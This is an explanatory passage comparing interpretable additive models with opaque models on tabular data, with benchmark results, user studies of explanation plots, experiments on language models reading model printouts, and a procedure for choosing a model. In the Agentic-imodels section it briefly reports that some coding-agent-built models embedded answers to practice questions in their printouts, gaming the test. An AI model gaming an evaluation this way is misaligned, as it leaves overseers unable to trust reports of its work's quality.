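Additive models do better in other comparisons. In *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off*, Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2024) tested seven kinds of GAM and seven common machine-learning models on 20 tabular datasets. After 68,500 training runs with an extensive search for good settings, they concluded that there is no strict trade-off between accuracy and readability. This is compatible with the *TabArena* ratings, because a readable model can do better than others on some datasets and still do worse on average.

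In medicine, readable models can be almost as accurate as opaque ones. In *Leveraging interpretable machine learning in intensive care*, Bohlen, Rosenberger and colleagues (2024) found that readable models scored only 0.2 to 0.9 percentage points lower in AUC than the best opaque models. This held even for models that used just 2.2% of the patient features.

Among readable models, the EBM is a strong default. Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, compared 16 readable methods on 137 regression and 79 yes-or-no classification datasets. EBMs ranked first in regression and led slightly in classification. Programs that search for a short formula came close in regression, with no statistically significant difference in accuracy. EBMs did worse on regression datasets with many inputs and few examples per input, while the formulas held up better. Billa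 and colleagues deleted rows with missing values, so their comparison doesn't test the separate bins that EBMs use for missing values.

### Images, text and complex interactions

Per-input tables suit images poorly because a pixel's meaning depends on its neighbours. A bright pixel might belong to a sleeve or a trouser leg. The best model with one-input functions that Kishimoto and colleagues tested classified 86.7% of small clothing pictures correctly, compared with 91.0% for a dense network, so it made almost one and a half times as many errors. Two-input functions closed part of this gap, as described earlier.

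Additive models have the same problem with text, because a table for the word "good" can't reverse its entry when the previous word is "not". Enouen and Liu describe the gap between additive and opaque models as extremely large for practical image and language tasks.

Data in columns can also contain interactions that tables miss, as in the RNA-splicing experiment described earlier. But a dense network doesn't always make good use of its ability to represent them. On Guillermo, a dataset with 4,296 inputs, Kishimoto and colleagues' dense network reached 77.4%, slightly below their model with 500 one-input functions.

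### What data scientists see in the plots

In 2020, Kaur, Nori and colleagues, in *Interpreting Interpretability*, tested whether data scientists could find errors with the help of explanation tools. They took census data on incomes, planted several common problems in them and trained two models. Six participants saw the plots of an additive model from InterpretML. Five others saw Shapley-value plots for a LightGBM model with almost the same accuracy. All eleven had a short tutorial and answered questions about the data and the model:

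| Problem | Participants who identified it |
|---|---|
| For 10% of high earners, the age was replaced by the average, 38 | 4 of 11 |
| The same employer type appeared under three names | 1 of 11 |
| Two columns both recorded education | 3 of 11 |
| Working hours had arbitrary bins | 3 of 11 |
| The data came from 1994 and might not suit current use | 10 of 11 |
| Misclassified examples suggested ways to improve the model | 8 of 11 |

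The false ages produced a spike in the predictions at age 38. Readers of tables should look for such spikes, but most participants missed this one. They did much better on the last two problems, which depended less on reading the response to one input. The counts combine both tools, so they don't show how well people read additive models in particular.

Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 data scientists. Few could accurately describe what the plots showed. Many trusted the tools too much, partly because the tools were publicly available and produced plots. Participants also leaned towards deploying a model even after noticing something suspicious, including when they saw manipulated, nonsensical explanations. More experienced data scientists did this less often.

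These results concern professional model builders, and members of the public may find the plots even harder to read. For *Quantifying Visual Properties of GAM Shape Plots* (2024), researchers recruited 83 people online and excluded 26 of them, almost a third, for failing a short test on reading line graphs. The remaining 57 compared plots from additive models and rated the mental effort each required. These ratings show which plots feel difficult, but people can still misread a plot that feels easy.

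### Fewer and smoother tables

Several of the experiments described here suggest that fewer tables are better, but none establishes how many a person can keep in mind at once. Kaur and colleagues cite work by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, who found that people could predict a model's output more easily when it had few inputs. Having few inputs didn't make people more or less willing to follow the model's predictions. Showing people too much of the model's workings could even make them worse at noticing its mistakes, because it overloaded them with information. Lage and colleagues found that longer explanations were harder for people to process.

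Removing tables can lower accuracy. On Kishimoto and colleagues' six datasets, models with 50 one-input functions were 1.1 to 4.8 percentage points less accurate than models with 500. Bohlen and colleagues' intensive-care models lost much less accuracy when they used only a small share of the inputs. The number of tables needed therefore depends on the data, and a developer can find it by removing the least important tables in steps and measuring the error after each step.

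The shape of each table also affects how well people understand it. *Shape Arithmetic Expressions* (2024) notes that researchers working on additive models often assume people can understand any one-input function from its plot, and calls this assumption too strong in some situations. A table with 200 jagged steps shows exactly how a neuron responds to an input, but a reader may remember only that the response rises.

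Sometimes a developer can simplify a table with little or no loss of accuracy. *Exploring and Interacting with the Set of Good Sparse Generalized Additive Models* (2023) describes a program that searches a set of models with nearly equal accuracy for one with the shape a user wants. In a diabetes model, the table for blood pressure had a jump at about 60. The program found an equally good model whose table only decreased. But when a user asked it to remove the jump by raising the entries to the left, no model in the set had that shape, and the closest one kept a small jump. A reader who wants a smoother table can use such a search to check whether one fits the data about as well, instead of smoothing the table by eye.

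### Language models as readers

A language model can read more tables than a person has time for. *Data Science with LLMs and Interpretable Models* (2024) describes an early attempt to use GPT-4 this way. The researchers gave it one graph at a time, so that even a model with hundreds of inputs would fit within its text limit. GPT-4 summarized individual graphs and combined the summaries into a description of the whole model. It also looked for surprising patterns in a pneumonia model, including in the graph for creatinine, a measure of kidney function. When asked to find the largest jumps in 31 graphs, the older GPT-3.5 found far fewer than GPT-4.

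*Agentic-imodels* measured this ability more systematically. The researchers trained models on artificial data, printed each one as text and asked GPT-4o questions about it. A question might ask for the prediction for a particular input, or for the input value that would produce a given output. These are the shares of 157 test questions that GPT-4o answered correctly:

| Model | Correct answers |
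|---|---|
| TabPFN-2.5 | 17% |
| EBM | 49% |
| Linear regression | 69% |
| HingeEBM, designed by a coding agent | 71% |

The EBM's printout describes the model exactly, but the EBM did poorly because the printout grows with the data. The coding agents that designed the new models kept the models' printouts short. One of these models, HingeEBM, also predicted almost as well as TabPFN-2.5. However, its printed equation simplifies the model that makes the predictions, so a correct answer to a test question doesn't guarantee that the equation describes the model faithfully. Some of the agents' other models included answers to the practice questions in their printouts and did worse on new questions.

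Short printouts also helped with real analysis. AI agents analysed 13 datasets, and GPT-4o scored their work by comparing it with that of human experts. Access to ten of the new models raised the average score by between 8% and 73%, depending on the agent. Pointing the agents to InterpretML, which includes the EBM, made little difference. *Agentic-imodels* does not establish whether the same printouts would help people.

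*Overlooked and Underutilized* (2026) warns against using language models to explain tabular predictions. Their explanations can sound plausible without matching how the prediction was calculated, and may draw on associations from other text instead of patterns in the data. Swapping the rows and columns of a data table can also disrupt their reasoning. However, a program can check any statement about a table neuron's response to an input against the entries in its lookup table.

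### The dispute over high-stakes decisions

Rudin's argument against explaining opaque models, described in the first section, leads to the rule in *Interpretable Machine Learning* that people should use readable models for high-stakes decisions whenever possible. One reason it gives is that most methods are similarly accurate on tabular data. It also notes that most benchmarks use fixed datasets that nobody cleans after seeing the results. In practice, a developer who finds an error in a learned table can correct the data and train again, but benchmark scores don't reflect this.

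Defenders of opaque models sometimes ask whether a patient would prefer an accurate robotic surgeon or a less accurate human one. *Interpretable Machine Learning* replies that a readable robotic surgeon would make this choice unnecessary, but that is true only if it is as accurate as the opaque one. The *TabArena* results show that additive models are often less accurate than opaque ones even on tabular data, though the gap is usually smaller than it is for linear models.

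A model can be readable without being additive. In *XNNTAB*, Elhadri, Schlötterer and Seifert (2025) built a network that adds up learned features, and they described each feature with a short rule, such as "under 20.5 years old and working at most 24.5 hours a week". The network's F1 score was at most 0.02 below XGBoost's on six of seven datasets. But the rules are approximate. The rules listed for the census data cover 24% to 82% of the examples that strongly activate a feature. Rudin's objection to approximate explanations therefore applies to these rules, but not to a table neuron's entries.

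Critics of readable models argue that plots create false confidence, and experiments by Kaur and colleagues support this. Equally accurate additive models can also show opposite patterns in the same data, as Chang and colleagues found for race and reoffending, and a reader who sees only one model won't notice. Critics also argue that people affected by a decision may care more about whether it is right than whether anyone can read the model.

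The more likely reviewers are to find serious errors, the more accuracy is worth giving up. Suppose 1,000 patients need treatment, and an opaque model finds 20 more of them than a table neuron does. Both models have learned a false rule, like the one about asthma, that causes 50 patients to miss treatment. Only the table neuron's reviewers have a chance to find and correct the rule. If that chance is above 20/50, or 40%, the table neuron does better on average.

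In Kaur and colleagues' experiment, 4 of 11 people (36%) found the false ages. If three reviewers each had that chance and worked independently, at least one would find the error about 74% of the time. Real reviewers may miss the same errors, so the true figure could be lower. Readability is therefore most useful when several people with relevant knowledge inspect the tables and have the authority to change the model.

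Part of an opaque model's measured advantage may even come from such false rules, because they improve its score on test data from the same source as the training data, as in the asthma example.

Enouen and Liu argue that Shapley-value explanations of an opaque model are generally trustworthy when an additive model can match the opaque model's accuracy, and that users should be wary of them when it can't. This weakens the case for using such explanations, because they are least reliable on data where the opaque model has the largest accuracy advantage.

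### A procedure for choosing

The following steps combine these results with the tests from earlier sections. The numbers are rules of thumb.

1. **Count the inputs and check their meaning.** Table neurons suit up to a few dozen inputs that the reader understands. With hundreds, remove tables until the error starts to rise, or rely on lists of contributions for single predictions. For raw images or text, choose another kind of model.
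2. **Measure the accuracy gap.** Train an additive model and a tuned set of boosted trees on the same data, and add a foundation model if the dataset is small enough. Compare their errors on new examples, overall and for important groups, with several random seeds. If the gap is no larger than the variation between seeds, prefer the table neuron.
3. **Measure the interactions.** If there is a clear gap, test for interactions in the score and add pair tables for the strongest ones. If about ten pair tables close most of the gap, keep them. If the gap remains, the data may need a model that can represent more complex interactions.
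4. **Check correlated inputs.** Retrain on resampled data and with another method. If an effect moves between tables, merge the inputs, drop one, or make claims only about their combined effect.
5. **Compare the costs of errors.** Estimate what the remaining accuracy gap would cost and what an undetected false rule would cost. If mistakes are cheap and easy to reverse, choose the more accurate model. If a false rule could do serious harm, accept a small loss of accuracy for the table neuron, provided that qualified people will review it. To find out whether their review works, plant an error in a copy of the model and see how many of them notice.
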